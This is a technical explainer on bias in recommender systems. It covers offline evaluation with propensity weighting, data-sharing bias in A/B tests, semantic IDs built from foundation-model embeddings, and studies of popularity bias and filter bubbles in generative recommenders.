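| Standard model | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Inverse propensity with exact weights | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Spotify's method | 0.722 | 0.721 |

The standard model relied on the meaningless feature and became less accurate when the correlation was absent. Exact weights prevented this drop, but they were unstable, which made the model less accurate to begin with. Spotify's method avoided almost all of both losses of accuracy.

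Spotify then ran a two-week A/B test with millions of users of its personalised playlists. The new model raised the number of tracks streamed by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. These gains are modest but statistically clear. The method's theory assumes that the data include all relevant confounders, which Felekis and colleagues say is almost certainly untrue of their production system. The test suggests the method can help anyway, at least with short-term engagement.

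### Why old logs favour the old model

The two Spotify models performed about equally well when Felekis and colleagues tested them on logged data before the live experiment. A company that relied on that test would have had no reason to launch the better one.

In the usual offline test, engineers hide some of the choices in a log and check whether a new model would have recommended the items users chose. Suppose the old model showed article A to 100 people and 30 clicked on it, while a new model would have shown them article B, which 40 would have clicked on. The test gives the old model 30 correct predictions and the new one none, because nobody was shown B. The more a new model differs from the old one, the fewer of its recommendations engineers can check against the log.

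Randomisation solves this problem. If the service had shown each article to 50 people at random, it would have recorded about 15 clicks on A and 20 on B. Engineers could then judge each model on the records where the random choice matched the model's own, which gives a click rate of 30% for the old model and 40% for the new one. Zhang and colleagues note that this method, called replay, is unbiased if the rules for randomising and selecting the records are known.

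If the old system chose some items more often than others, engineers can adapt the inverse propensity formula to estimate how a new model would perform:

estimated value = average of (new model's probability of showing the item ÷ old system's probability) × observed reaction

If the new model would always show an item that the old system showed 1% of the time, each matching record has a weight of 100. In the worst case, the company would need about 100 times as many records as in a live test of the new model for the same precision.

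Candidate generation makes the problem worse, because an item it leaves out cannot appear at all. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, considers a company that wants to replace a candidate generator that finds popular items with one that finds rarer ones. Standard tests of how well a generator retrieves relevant items may favour the existing generator, even if the later ranking stage could make better use of the rarer items. The log may contain too few reactions to those items to reveal their advantage.

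Chapagain proposes estimating each system's value with a doubly robust formula, then subtracting a penalty that grows with how much the estimate relies on rarely recorded combinations of generator and item. The penalty avoids launching a system because of a few heavily weighted clicks. But it favours systems that resemble the old one, so a company that always chose this way might never collect the data that would justify a bigger change. Embeddings computed from an item's content can partly make up for the missing data, because they do not require past clicks.

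### What randomly inserted videos reveal

Zhang and colleagues used randomised data from Kuaishou to measure how misleading ordinary logs are. In April and May 2022, Kuaishou sometimes replaced a video in a user's list with one picked at random from a pool of 7,583. The researchers compared these random insertions with ordinary recommendations for the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos.

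On average, users watched 33.6% of a video's length when the system recommended it as usual and 13.3% when it appeared at random. The people and videos were the same, so the gap must come from how the service matched people to videos and the circumstances in which it showed each video. Some of the gap could be due to the time of day or the video's position in the list, which the data do not record.

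About 27% of the gap came from the ordinary feed favouring different videos within each category. The other 73% remained when the researchers compared how much of the same video people watched. This is consistent with the system being good at finding the right viewers for each video, although the researchers warn that their calculation does not identify causes.

The audit matters for staff who use average watch time to decide which categories to promote. The ordinary logs greatly exaggerated how much of a video people would watch if the service showed it to them at random, but they were more reliable for ranking the 38 categories. The watch-time rankings from the ordinary logs and from videos shown at random had a correlation of 0.78 and shared seven of their top ten categories. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44, and six of the top ten matched.

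A simple correction can look more effective than it is. Subtracting each user's average watch time and then adding the average from the random insertions reduced the error in the category figures by 80%. Most of that reduction came from correcting the overall level. The error in the differences between categories fell by only 21%, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the correction would lead to better decisions about which categories to promote.

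A more useful method was to measure the gap for each category in one period and apply it to the next. The researchers used data from 22 to 30 April to correct the ordinary averages for 1 to 8 May. The average error was 0.185 without a correction, 0.053 with the same correction for every category, and 0.025 with a separate correction for each. A service that regularly inserts a few random videos could therefore keep its figures fairly accurate, though the test covered only one week on one service.

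The main comparison included only users who had seen at least five categories in the ordinary feed, about half the total. This excluded anyone whose feed had narrowed to two or three subjects, so the audit provides little evidence about the users for whom a biased log might matter most.

A service that uses random data to measure its bias also has to show some users worse recommendations. People watched less than half as much of the randomly inserted videos as of the recommended ones.

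### When test groups train each other's models

In an A/B test, each group reacts to its own model's recommendations, so the test does not depend on old logs in the same way. But if the service adds both groups' reactions to one log and retrains both models on it, each model also learns from the other group. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

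A recommender service with millions of users randomly assigned whole countries to either its old algorithm or a new one that gave more prominence to recent content. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, users engaged more with the promoted content if their country's past viewing was similar to that of countries with the new algorithm. Data from the countries with the new algorithm had apparently influenced recommendations in the others. If so, the comparison understated the effect of the change, because the control group had received some of it too.

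#### How a test can pick the worse model

Sharing data can even reverse the result. Suppose a service has two songs, A and B, which 50% and 60% of listeners like, respectively. One algorithm always plays whichever song has done better so far. On its own, it settles on A half the time because of an unlucky start, so it satisfies 55% of listeners on average. A second algorithm picks a song at random 10% of the time and otherwise plays the one that appears better. It soon identifies B as the better song and satisfies 59.5% of listeners.

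When an A/B test uses a shared log, the cautious algorithm can learn from the curious algorithm's experiments. It plays B to everyone and satisfies 60% of them, while the curious algorithm satisfies 59.5% because it keeps experimenting. The company therefore launches the cautious algorithm, the experiments stop, and satisfaction may eventually fall to 55%.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved for several standard algorithms when a test favours the wrong one because the two being compared share data. They measured regret, the total loss compared with always choosing the best item. An algorithm that never experiments has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds when it runs alone. If it shares data with one that does experiment, its regret stays below a fixed limit, and the test wrongly favours it. If the worse algorithm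 is worse because it experiments too much, the test still picks the right one, since sharing data does not remove the regret from the worse algorithm's own experiments.

They also propose a check that fits how companies already launch changes, which is usually by moving users to the apparent winner in stages. If overall performance falls as more users move, the winner may have been relying on data from the shrinking group. In the two-song example, however, even a small curious group might provide enough data to identify B, so the decline might not appear until almost everyone had moved.

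#### Separating the data

The obvious remedy is to train each model only on data from its own group in the A/B test. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) gives another reason to do so. Suppose an old model uses the time of day and recommends films mainly in the evening, when people click more on everything. A new model without access to the time may wrongly learn from the old model's log that people prefer films, and recommend them all day. If engineers retrain the new model each day on only the previous day's data, the mistake disappears once its own recommendations fill the log. But in an A/B test with a shared log, the old model keeps adding data in which films appear mostly in the evening, so the mistake never disappears.

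Separate logs fix this, but they leave each model with less data. If the new model has 1% of users, it trains on 1% of the data while the other trains on 99%, and it may perform worse for that reason alone. A fairer design compares two small groups of equal size and leaves everyone else out. Both models are still weaker than they would be with all the data, so the test may favour a model that performs well with little data, even if the other would be better after launch. Running separate training pipelines for many tests at once is also expensive.

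Brennan and colleagues simulated two other designs. One puts users with similar tastes in the same group, so that most of the data relevant to a user comes from people served by the same algorithm. This keeps all the data in use, but how well it works depends on how accurately the service can sort its users. The other divides the items as well as the users, so each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. Both designs reduced the bias somewhat, but smaller catalogues and smaller training sets introduced new errors.

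*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes to keep the shared log and weight its records. A second model estimates how likely each record was to come from either group, and each algorithm gives less weight to records it probably would not have produced. In the example with two songs, the cautious algorithm would learn little from the other group's experiments, and the test would come closer to showing how it performs alone. But like other propensity methods, this one depends on estimated probabilities, and if those are wrong, the comparison can still be misleading.

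## How foundation-model embeddings enter a recommender

Many recommenders identify each item by an arbitrary number, so book 892 might be a cookery book and book 893 a thriller. Li, Salah and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDs That Mean Something* that such numbers make items easy to look up, but nothing the system learns about one item carries over to similar ones. The system learns an embedding for each number from clicks, so a new item's embedding starts out random or empty.

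*GateSID* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2027) reports that 20% of new items in data from Alibaba's international shopping business had a click-based embedding made up entirely of zeros. Such an embedding has a dot product of 0 with every user's embedding, whatever the user likes.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad text, image, audio or video data and reused for many tasks. It can compute an embedding from a new video's pictures, sound and title before anyone has clicked on it. Suppose the two numbers in each embedding again stand for cooking and football, and a service represents users by the average embedding of the videos they have watched. Someone who has watched videos at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) has an average of (0.8, 0.2). Two new videos then arrive:

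| New video | Content embedding | Score from content | Score from an all-zero click embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.66 | 0 |
| Match highlights | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 | 0 |

The content embeddings rank the bread video first, while the click embeddings cannot tell the two apart. Real systems usually add a small network that learns from older items how content relates to people's choices and applies this to new ones. But a charming bread video and a dull one may have almost the same content embedding, so it still takes clicks to find out which one people prefer.

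### A frozen embedding as an extra input

The simplest approach is to compute each item's embedding once and give it to the recommender as an additional input. Engineers call the embedding frozen because training the recommender does not change it.

Netflix uses frozen embeddings to choose the artwork and preview clip that each subscriber sees for a title, but not to choose the titles themselves. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how CLIP, a model that gives images and matching text similar embeddings, turns each piece of artwork into 768 numbers. A small network combines these with the embedding learned from clicks. CLIP runs only when Netflix adds new artwork, so it does not slow down the page.

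Netflix previously had a separate model for each of five artwork formats. It tested three changes for at least four weeks, using an internal "core discovery metric".

| Change | Effect on the discovery metric |
|---|---|
| Image embeddings added to the five models | −0.027% (not significant) |
| One model for all formats, no image embeddings | +0.024% (not significant) |
| One model for all formats, with image embeddings | +0.127% |

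The researchers think the models for rarely used formats had too few examples to learn which visual features people respond to. A single model could learn this from the common formats and apply it to the rest. If so, image embeddings reduce the need for clicks on each new picture, but training the model still takes many clicks on other pictures.

Netflix then redesigned its television home screen, making a rarely used format the main one. Over a month, the combined model raised streaming hours by 0.184% compared with a group that kept the old models. Kong and colleagues extrapolate this to about 350 million extra hours a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the old models were at their weakest just after the redesign and would have improved as clicks accumulated.

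Embeddings of the video frames in preview clips raised Netflix's main streaming metric by 0.187% over five weeks. Embeddings that also covered sound and dialogue raised it by 0.193%. The researchers write that using several kinds of input "decisively beats any single modality", but a difference of 0.006 percentage points does not support such a strong claim.

### From an embedding to a semantic ID

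Long embeddings take a lot of storage and bandwidth. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Tokens are All You Need* that a history of 200 videos, each represented by 256 numbers, adds about 200 kilobytes to every training example. A semantic ID avoids this by replacing each embedding with a few codes.

The usual method is residual quantisation. It uses several codebooks, which are numbered lists of reference embeddings. The system finds the entry in the first codebook that is closest to the item's embedding and subtracts it. It then matches the remainder, called the residual, to the second codebook, and so on. If r₀ is the item's embedding, the rule at each level k is:

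cₖ = the number of the entry in codebook k closest to rₖ₋₁

rₖ = rₖ₋₁ − that entry

Suppose the two numbers now stand for cooking and travel. The first codebook contains (1, 0) as code 1 and (0, 1) as code 2. The second contains (0.5, 0) as code 1 and (0, 0.5) as code 2. A Thai curry recipe at (0.9, 0.4) is closest to (1, 0) in the first codebook, which leaves a residual of (−0.1, 0.4). The residual is closest to (0, 0.5) in the second, so the recipe's semantic ID is (1, 2). Adding the two entries gives (1, 0.5), which is close to the original embedding.

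| Video | Embedding | Residual after first code | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai curry recipe | (0.9, 0.4) | (−0.1, 0.4) | (1, 2) |
| Street-food tour of Bangkok | (0.7, 0.6) | (−0.3, 0.6) | (1, 2) |
| Bangkok travel guide | (0.6, 0.7) | (0.6, −0.3) | (2, 1) |

The recipe and the food tour have the same ID, which engineers call a collision. The food tour is closer to the travel guide than to the recipe, yet it shares no code with the guide because a boundary in the first codebook separates them. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites research showing that quantisation substantially changes which items are close neighbours.

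Real codebooks are much larger, and their entries come from grouping the embeddings of actual items. In *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) used three codebooks of 256 entries each, which allow about 16.8 million combinations. In a smaller version for beauty products, one of the four possible first codes covered mostly hair products, and the second code divided such groups more finely. They handled collisions by adding another number, so two items that shared (7, 1, 4) would become (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1).

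Collisions can also make a system look better than it is. In one test in *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation* (2026), the top ten predictions appeared to include the user's next item 13.3% of the time, but that figure counted any item with the right codes as correct. The system found the exact item only 6.5% of the time.

### Semantic IDs in existing models

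A ranking model can learn embeddings for codes instead of individual items. For a video with the ID (5, 2, 7), one of YouTube's methods combines the learned embeddings for (5), (5, 2) and (5, 2, 7). If 5 stands for music and (5, 2) for jazz, a new jazz video benefits immediately from clicks on older jazz videos. Li, Yuan and colleagues report that YouTube used this method to replace all video numbers in its home page ranking model. The main metrics did not change, but the click-through rates YouTube uses to judge freshness rose by 0.59% to 1.11%.

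YouTube also uses the codes for a second purpose. Adding up the codebook entries gives an approximate content embedding, as in the curry example, and a small network adapts it to the recommender. This lets the model use the content of every video in a long history without storing the full embeddings. The researchers compared this method with a system that already used semantic IDs in the first way. Adding it to the ranking model for the watch page raised "satisfied engagement" by 0.80% on that page and 0.09% across YouTube. The site-wide figure rose by 0.08% when the method was added to the home page ranking model, and by 0.06% when it was added to a model that finds candidate videos. The researchers describe "satisfied engagement" in terms of long watch time and actions such as likes and saves. They do not mention asking users whether they were satisfied.

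Kuaishou has tested semantic IDs in the model that finds candidate videos for its shopping service. *Beyond Static Collision Handling* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that pushes items with shared codes apart unless their content is similar enough to justify the overlap. In a four-day test on tens of millions of users, the value of sales rose by 0.98%, orders by 0.91% and sales per thousand views by 1.16%. The test was too short to show whether more of those shoppers came back.

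At Alibaba, Zhu and colleagues vary how much the ranking model relies on content. They calculate a content weight between 0 and 1 from the item's embedding, age, and recent exposure and clicks. The weight is higher for new items but stays near 0.45 even for old ones, which suggests that content remains useful after clicks have accumulated. In a one-month test, the method raised the value of sales by 2.6% and click-through rate by 1.1%.

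### Generating an item one code at a time

A generative recommender produces the codes of the next item instead of scoring a list of items. Rajput and colleagues convert a user's history into a sequence of codes and train a transformer to continue it, much as a language model continues a sentence. For an ID with three codes, the probability of an item is:

P(c₁, c₂, c₃) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given c₁ and c₂)

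All these probabilities also depend on the user's history. Suppose each ID has only two codes, and the model gives the first a 60% chance of being 1 and a 40% chance of being 2.

| Semantic ID | First code | Second code, given the first | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| (1, 2) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| (2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| (2, 2) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The most likely item is (2, 1), but a system that keeps only the more likely first code will choose 1 and can never reach that item. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial IDs at each step. Keeping two would be enough here.

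On a real service, the first code still rules out most of the catalogue. The music service Yandex Music uses codebooks of 32,000 entries and keeps 1,024 partial IDs, according to *Sona Technical Report* (2026). At most about 3% of the first codes therefore survive the first step. An ordinary embedding search also discards most items, but it can in principle compare each one with the user separately, so a folk song that suits a metal fan unusually well could still score highly. A generative recommender loses that song if it drops the song's first code, however well the later codes would have matched.

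New items can share codes with older ones, but this does not guarantee that they will be recommended. In a test with unseen products, Rajput and colleagues made new items eligible if their first three codes, which came from the content embedding, matched those of an ID the model had generated. They also capped the share of recommendations that new items could take up.

#### Results from live services

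Yandex replaced more than 15 candidate generators and its ranking models with a single model that generates tracks and then ranks them. It tested this on smart speakers, where music starts without the listener choosing an artist or genre. *TGR* (2026) describes a smaller change at the Chinese company Tencent, which added a generative model as one source of candidates on a media platform. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a comparison between a generative recommender and a traditional one on the home page of 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace.

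| Service | Length of test | Reported gains |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex Music | 7 days | Active users +4.53%, listening time +6.30%, likes +11.42% |
| Tencent | 2 weeks | Click-through rate +0.60%, reading time +1.70% |
| 1688 | 15 days | Value of sales +25.3% |

Some of these gains are large, but they come from comparing whole systems, so they do not show how much the foundation model contributed. The 1688 recommender beat an earlier generative model by only 3.4%, so most of its 25.3% gain over the traditional recommender had already come with that earlier model. The earlier model and the traditional recommender may have differed in many other ways. Yandex ran an earlier test that separated two of its changes. Replacing only the ranking model raised active users by 1.22%, while replacing candidate generation as well raised them by 2.72%.

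Yandex's system also delivers an updated model every ten minutes, and a listener's reaction typically affects the live model within 45 minutes. The feedback loop can therefore repeat many times a day.

#### Engagement is not exposure

Higher engagement does not show that people are seeing a wider range of items. Suppose a service shows one video to each of 1,000 users. The old model shows 500 different videos and gets 100 clicks, while a new model shows 50 different videos and gets 110. Engagement has risen by 10%, but at least 450 of the original videos are no longer shown to anyone. A model that showed 800 different videos could also have raised engagement by 10%.

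The Netflix, YouTube and Kuaishou papers give no figures for how exposure is spread across items. Li, Yuan and colleagues do say their change reduced popularity bias, and Zhu and colleagues say diversity remained stable at Alibaba, but they don't explain how they measured it. The 1688 researchers measured the exposure of tail items, but compared their system only with the earlier generative model.

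### Why click data returns to the codes

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *SIDRec* that two products with nearly identical descriptions may appeal to different buyers because of their brand or price, while computer mice and USB flash drives look nothing alike but often attract the same customers. Codes based only on content miss both patterns. For this reason, *Learnable Item Tokenization for Generative Recommendation* (2024) made an early case for building click patterns into the codes.

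At Yandex, a foundation model processes the first 90 seconds of each track along with its title, artists and tags. Before quantisation, a smaller network adjusts the resulting embeddings so that related tracks move closer together. With a simpler audio model, adding this kind of training raised the share of held-out tracks that appeared in the top ten predictions from 18.5% to 20.1%. Once trained, the network needs only a track's content, so a new track can still get a useful ID immediately.

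Which tracks count as "related" depends heavily on Yandex's old recommender. Yandex trained the network on 220 to 240 million pairs of tracks that the old system had recommended together, and only 20 million pairs that people had often listened to together. More than 90% of the pairs reflect the old system's choices. If that system tended to group hits with hits, the new codes may do the same, even though they start from the sound of the music. Yandex limits this by penalising embeddings that move too far from the original content.

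Rajput and colleagues argue that semantic IDs make a recommender less prone to the feedback loop, because the model shares what it learns across similar items. This argument is strongest for IDs built from content alone, because IDs trained on old recommendations can bring back some of the exposure bias that content embeddings might have avoided. The simulations with office products in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* suggest that IDs based on click data can also carry over popularity bias, although the effect depended on the catalogue and the model.

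Clicks can strongly influence the codes. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues combined a click-based embedding with a content embedding for each item, then randomly swapped the click-based embeddings between items. The first code changed for 51% of electronics products, 53% of beauty products and 93% of films. The new codes were usually similar to the original ones, so these items did not move to random parts of the catalogue. Leaving out the click-based embeddings reduced accuracy on the electronics data by only about 0.4%, though the model still adjusted its codes to predict clicks. Their method also helps new items less, because a new item has no click-based embedding to combine with its content embedding.

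Another option is to encode meaning and click behaviour separately. *From a Static Multi-Level Small Semantic Codebook to a Dynamic Single-Level Large Semantic Codebook* (2026) describes a live system that gives each item a code for its meaning, drawn from one large codebook, and a second code based on clicks, which only distinguishes items with the same first code. In a five-day test, the system raised the service's main consumption metric by 0.79% compared with the three-code system it replaced.

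## Whether foundation-model embeddings widen or narrow exposure

An embedding computed from an item's content could widen or narrow what people see. A little-known film gets as detailed an embedding as a hit, which should help a recommender find an audience for it. But the recommender looks for films with similar content, so someone who watches one space adventure may be recommended little else.

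### What text and clicks each find

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Semantic-Collaborative Integration*, built two recommenders for each of three Amazon catalogues (films, books and video games). One was LightGCN, which learns embeddings only from records of who chose what. The other used BGE-M3, a foundation model, to turn each item's title, category and description into an embedding. The researchers left BGE-M3 unchanged and used people's choices only to train a layer that reduces each embedding from 1,024 numbers to 64.

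The text-based and click-based recommenders were about equally accurate. The text-based recommender's top 20 films included 11.4% of the films people went on to choose, compared with 11.0% for the click-based one, which did slightly better on books and games. But the two recommenders gave the same person very different lists. The average Jaccard overlap between the lists was 6% for films, 15% for books and 19% for games. For two 20-item lists, a 6% overlap means only two or three shared titles, and a 19% overlap means about six.

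Wang and colleagues then trained a model that combined both kinds of embedding and tested each half separately. The table shows the share of people's later choices that appeared in the top 20.

| Items | Text half | Click half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, least popular 60% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Books, most popular 20% | 19.2% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| Films, least popular 60% | 8.8% | 4.7% | 8.8% |
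| Films, most popular 20% | 11.3% | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| Games, least popular 60% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Games, most popular 20% | 15.3% | 23.2% | 27.2% |

The text half was roughly two to three times as good at finding the less popular items people wanted. It was still better at finding popular items than less popular ones, perhaps because its final layer was trained on people's choices. The table counts only correct recommendations, not all the less popular items in the lists. It is therefore evidence that text can help these items reach people who want them, but it doesn't measure exposure.

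The researchers also tested whether a network could predict a film's click-based embedding from its text. A large network did this almost perfectly for the films it trained on but failed on films it had not seen. A linear formula accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the embeddings of unseen films. A film's description therefore leaves out much of what determines who will choose it.

#### More of the same

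Comparing film similarity based on text with similarity based on clicks suggests how content embeddings could narrow a feed. For *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*, the closest films by text were other editions and sequels, while the closest by clicks were *Passengers*, *Ant-Man* and *Star Trek Beyond*. An X-Men fan got more X-Men from the text-based recommender and assorted blockbusters from the click-based one.

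A list of obscure films from one series would score well on a measure of popularity bias but badly on a measure of individual variety. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the difference and did not measure the variety of each person's list. The risk of being kept within one theme is therefore plausible, but their study does not show how common it is.

### Fifteen rounds of retraining

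In the simulation mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues followed four recommenders through 15 rounds of users reacting to recommendations and the system retraining, effects that a single list cannot show. SASRec and Mamba4Rec are traditional models that score each item against the user's history. TIGER (the design by Rajput and colleagues described above) and OneRec (which is built on a language model) generate each item one code at a time.

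The researchers used Amazon records for 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games. A language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote a profile of each buyer from their purchases and reviews, then simulated that buyer. In each round, the recommender offered five products and the simulated buyer had to pick exactly one. The researchers added the choice to the buyer's history and retrained the recommender. After every five rounds, the language model revised the profile based on the buyer's choices.

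The variety of categories in each buyer's recommendations usually declined, and the early declines were sharpest under the traditional models. The table shows the average overlap between buyers after the last round and the Gini coefficient of exposure for toys.

| Recommender | Overlap, office products | Overlap, toys | Gini, toys, first round | Gini, toys, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (traditional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 | 0.907 |
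| Mamba4Rec (traditional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 | 0.760 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 | 0.970 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 | 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to information cocoons. The results for office products support this, as buyers' lists overlapped least under the two generative models and OneRec continued to recommend the largest share of the catalogue.

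The results for toys are less favourable. OneRec's lists overlapped more than those of either traditional model, and it recommended fewer different toys than any other model. Both generative models also concentrated exposure heavily from the first round. OneRec's Gini coefficient rose by only 0.013, but it had little room to rise, so the small change doesn't show that the model resists narrowing.

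TIGER had both the lowest overlap and the highest Gini coefficient on toys. This can happen when a system recommends different selections from a small pool. If TIGER spread its recommendations evenly over 358 of the 11,924 toys, the Gini coefficient would be 0.97, but only about 7% of pairs of buyers would have even one of their five recommended toys in common. Sellers of the other 11,566 toys would get no exposure.

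#### Narrowing inside the codes

In a generative recommender, recommendations can also cluster around a few first codes while the individual products still differ.

Yang and colleagues measured this as the entropy of the codes in each buyer's list. For TIGER on office products, entropy fell by 54% for the first code, 40% for the second and 13% for the third. The ten most common first codes rose from 27% of recommendations at the start to 87% at the end. For OneRec, entropy fell by 18%, 19% and 13%, so the idea that narrowing occurs mainly in the early codes fits TIGER much better than OneRec.

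A shop's category labels might not reveal this change, because the regions the codes describe need not match the shop's categories. For the same reason, buyers won't necessarily notice less variety when there are fewer codes.

The researchers then compared codes based on product descriptions with codes based on SASRec's click-based embeddings. For TIGER on office products, the number of different code combinations fell much further with click-based codes. A likely reason is that products people often buy together, including many popular ones, start out with similar codes, and the feedback loop reinforces these groups. But the source of the codes made little difference to OneRec on office products, and on toys OneRec's later codes narrowed less when they came from clicks. The evidence that click-based codes make narrowing worse therefore comes mainly from TIGER on office products.

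Larger versions of OneRec kept more of their codes in use. After the last round on toys, the version with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) still used 129 of 256 first codes and 233 of 256 third codes, while the version with 0.5 billion used 63 and 70. The difference was smaller on office products, and the study tested no version larger than 3 billion parameters.

#### How far to trust the simulated buyers

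Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the simulated buyers against real behaviour on these datasets, and that they ran each configuration only once. Some of the differences between models could therefore be due to chance. OneRec's final overlap on toys was only 0.007 above SASRec's, and it had been as high as 0.103 in the fourth round.

The set-up also makes the feedback loop unusually strong. Buyers could not search, leave or reject all five products, whereas users in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation sometimes chose on their own. Real buyers in the office data averaged about 11 recorded interactions, so by the end more than half of a typical history was simulated. In a real shop, the recommender would have much more independent evidence of what people wanted.

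The buyers may also be more alike than real people are, because the same language model interprets all their different profiles and the researchers set it to give the same answer whenever it received the same input. The model chooses by reading product descriptions, which could favour recommenders whose codes come from those descriptions. Real buyers also respond to pictures, prices and advice from friends. These weaknesses affect all four recommenders, so the comparison between them is more informative than the absolute figures, but some recommenders may be affected more than others.

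### Why generative recommenders favour hits

In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found severe popularity bias in the generative recommenders LC-Rec, LETTER and ED². The most popular 20% of the catalogue (head items) made up more than 97% of the recommendation lists. In data on musical instruments, for example, LC-Rec recommended head items 24,212 times and the remaining (tail) items 560 times. These counts add up to the number of users, which suggests they cover only each user's top recommendation.

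Some preference for popular items is reasonable, because people choose them more often. But in LC-Rec's top ten lists for instruments, the share of popular ("head") items was about 34 percentage points higher than in people's past choices.

#### Rare codes get few chances to learn

Yin and colleagues trace part of the problem to training. When a model predicts the next code, training raises the probability of the correct code and lowers the probabilities of the others. Leaving out a factor that depends on the user, the size of each adjustment is:

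push up when the code is correct = 1 − p

push down when another code is correct = p

Suppose a rare code is correct in one of 1,000 examples, and the model gives it a probability of 1% each time. The code gets one upward push of 0.99 and 999 downward pushes of 0.01, which total 9.99. Codes for popular items are correct more often, so they get many more upward pushes. The researchers call the shortage of upward pushes for rare codes "gradient starvation".

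This explains why a model learns little about rare items, but it does not fully explain why the model would underrate them. Once the rare code's probability has fallen to 0.1%, its true frequency in the example, the upward and downward pushes on it balance and it stops falling. The proof in the paper treats the rare upward pushes as zero, so it leaves out this balance. A model with accurate probabilities could still fill its lists with popular items, because it recommends only the most probable items. If ten popular guitars each have a 2% chance of being someone's next purchase and 800 rare ones each have a 0.1% chance, the popular guitars fill a list of ten, although the person is four times as likely to buy a rare one.

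#### A small bias at every step

A model generates an item in several steps, and a bias can compound across them. Suppose it chooses between a popular code and a rare one at each of three steps, and the two should be equally likely. An item made of three popular codes and an item made of three rare ones should then each have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

If the model makes the popular code 1.5 times as likely as the rare one at each step, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the popular item's probability rises to 21.6% and the rare item's falls to 6.4%. The popular item is then about 3.4 times as likely as the rare one (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375). The researchers' formula implies that the rare item's probability should fall at least 3.4-fold, but in this example it falls by only about half. Compounding can still be serious, particularly when the model keeps only the most likely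 partial codes and drops the rare item early.

#### What a larger model changes

Yin and colleagues write that increasing LC-Rec's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not by itself remove the bias, though their detailed results for instruments show some improvement. The average popularity of the top ten recommendations fell by about a third, and the rate at which those lists included the correct tail item rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. The larger model was still strongly biased, as head items' excess share of the lists fell only from about 36 to 31 percentage points.

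#### The remedy and its cost

The researchers' own recommender, Ghost, changes both the codes and the training. It assigns codes to head items first, then gives each tail item the codes of the head item it most resembles, plus a few extra. If a popular guitar has the codes (3, 8, 1, 5), a similar but little-known guitar might have (3, 8, 1, 5, 2, 7). The two guitars no longer compete at each of the first four steps, only after them, when the model either stops or continues.

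During training, Ghost also applies a penalty whenever the correct answer is a tail item, lowering the probabilities of five popular items with similar content but different codes.

The table compares Ghost with LC-Rec, which was generally the most accurate of the standard models. The hit rate is how often the top ten recommendations included the person's next item. Average popularity is the average number of times the recommended items appear in the training data.

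| Data and recommender | Hit rate, all items | Hit rate, tail items | Average popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, LC-Rec | 10.5% | 0.4% | 339 |
| Instruments, Ghost | 10.2% | 1.7% | 210 |
| Art and craft supplies, LC-Rec | 11.0% | 2.7% | 119 |
| Art and craft supplies, Ghost | 10.0% | 3.9% | 65 |
| Video games, LC-Rec | 9.4% | 2.4% | 151 |
| Video games, Ghost | 8.4% | 3.9% | 106 |

Ghost's overall hit rate was about 7% lower than LC-Rec's on average, but tail items made up 38% of Ghost's recommendations for instruments, compared with 2% of LC-Rec's. Even the version of Ghost with 0.6 billion parameters found tail items more often than LC-Rec did with 8 billion.

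Most of the improvement came from the new codes. Without the training penalty, the hit rate for tail items on instruments was still 1.6%, but without the new codes it fell to about 1.0%. Longer codes for tail items did not help much on their own, so the benefit came from sharing codes with similar popular items. A possible drawback is that a rare item that resembles no popular item must still take the codes of the closest one.

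Yin and colleagues say that Ghost "effectively breaks the filter bubble", but they measured popularity and accuracy rather than the range of subjects each person saw.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Yang and colleagues say that generative recommenders are less prone to information cocoons, while Yin and colleagues find severe popularity bias in them. These findings are largely compatible because recommendations can span several categories and still all be bestsellers, such as the most popular stapler, printer and desk lamp. Where the studies measure something similar, they largely agree. By the last round of Yang and colleagues' simulation, all four recommenders had a Gini coefficient of at least 0.966 on office products, and both generative models exceeded 0.91 on toys.

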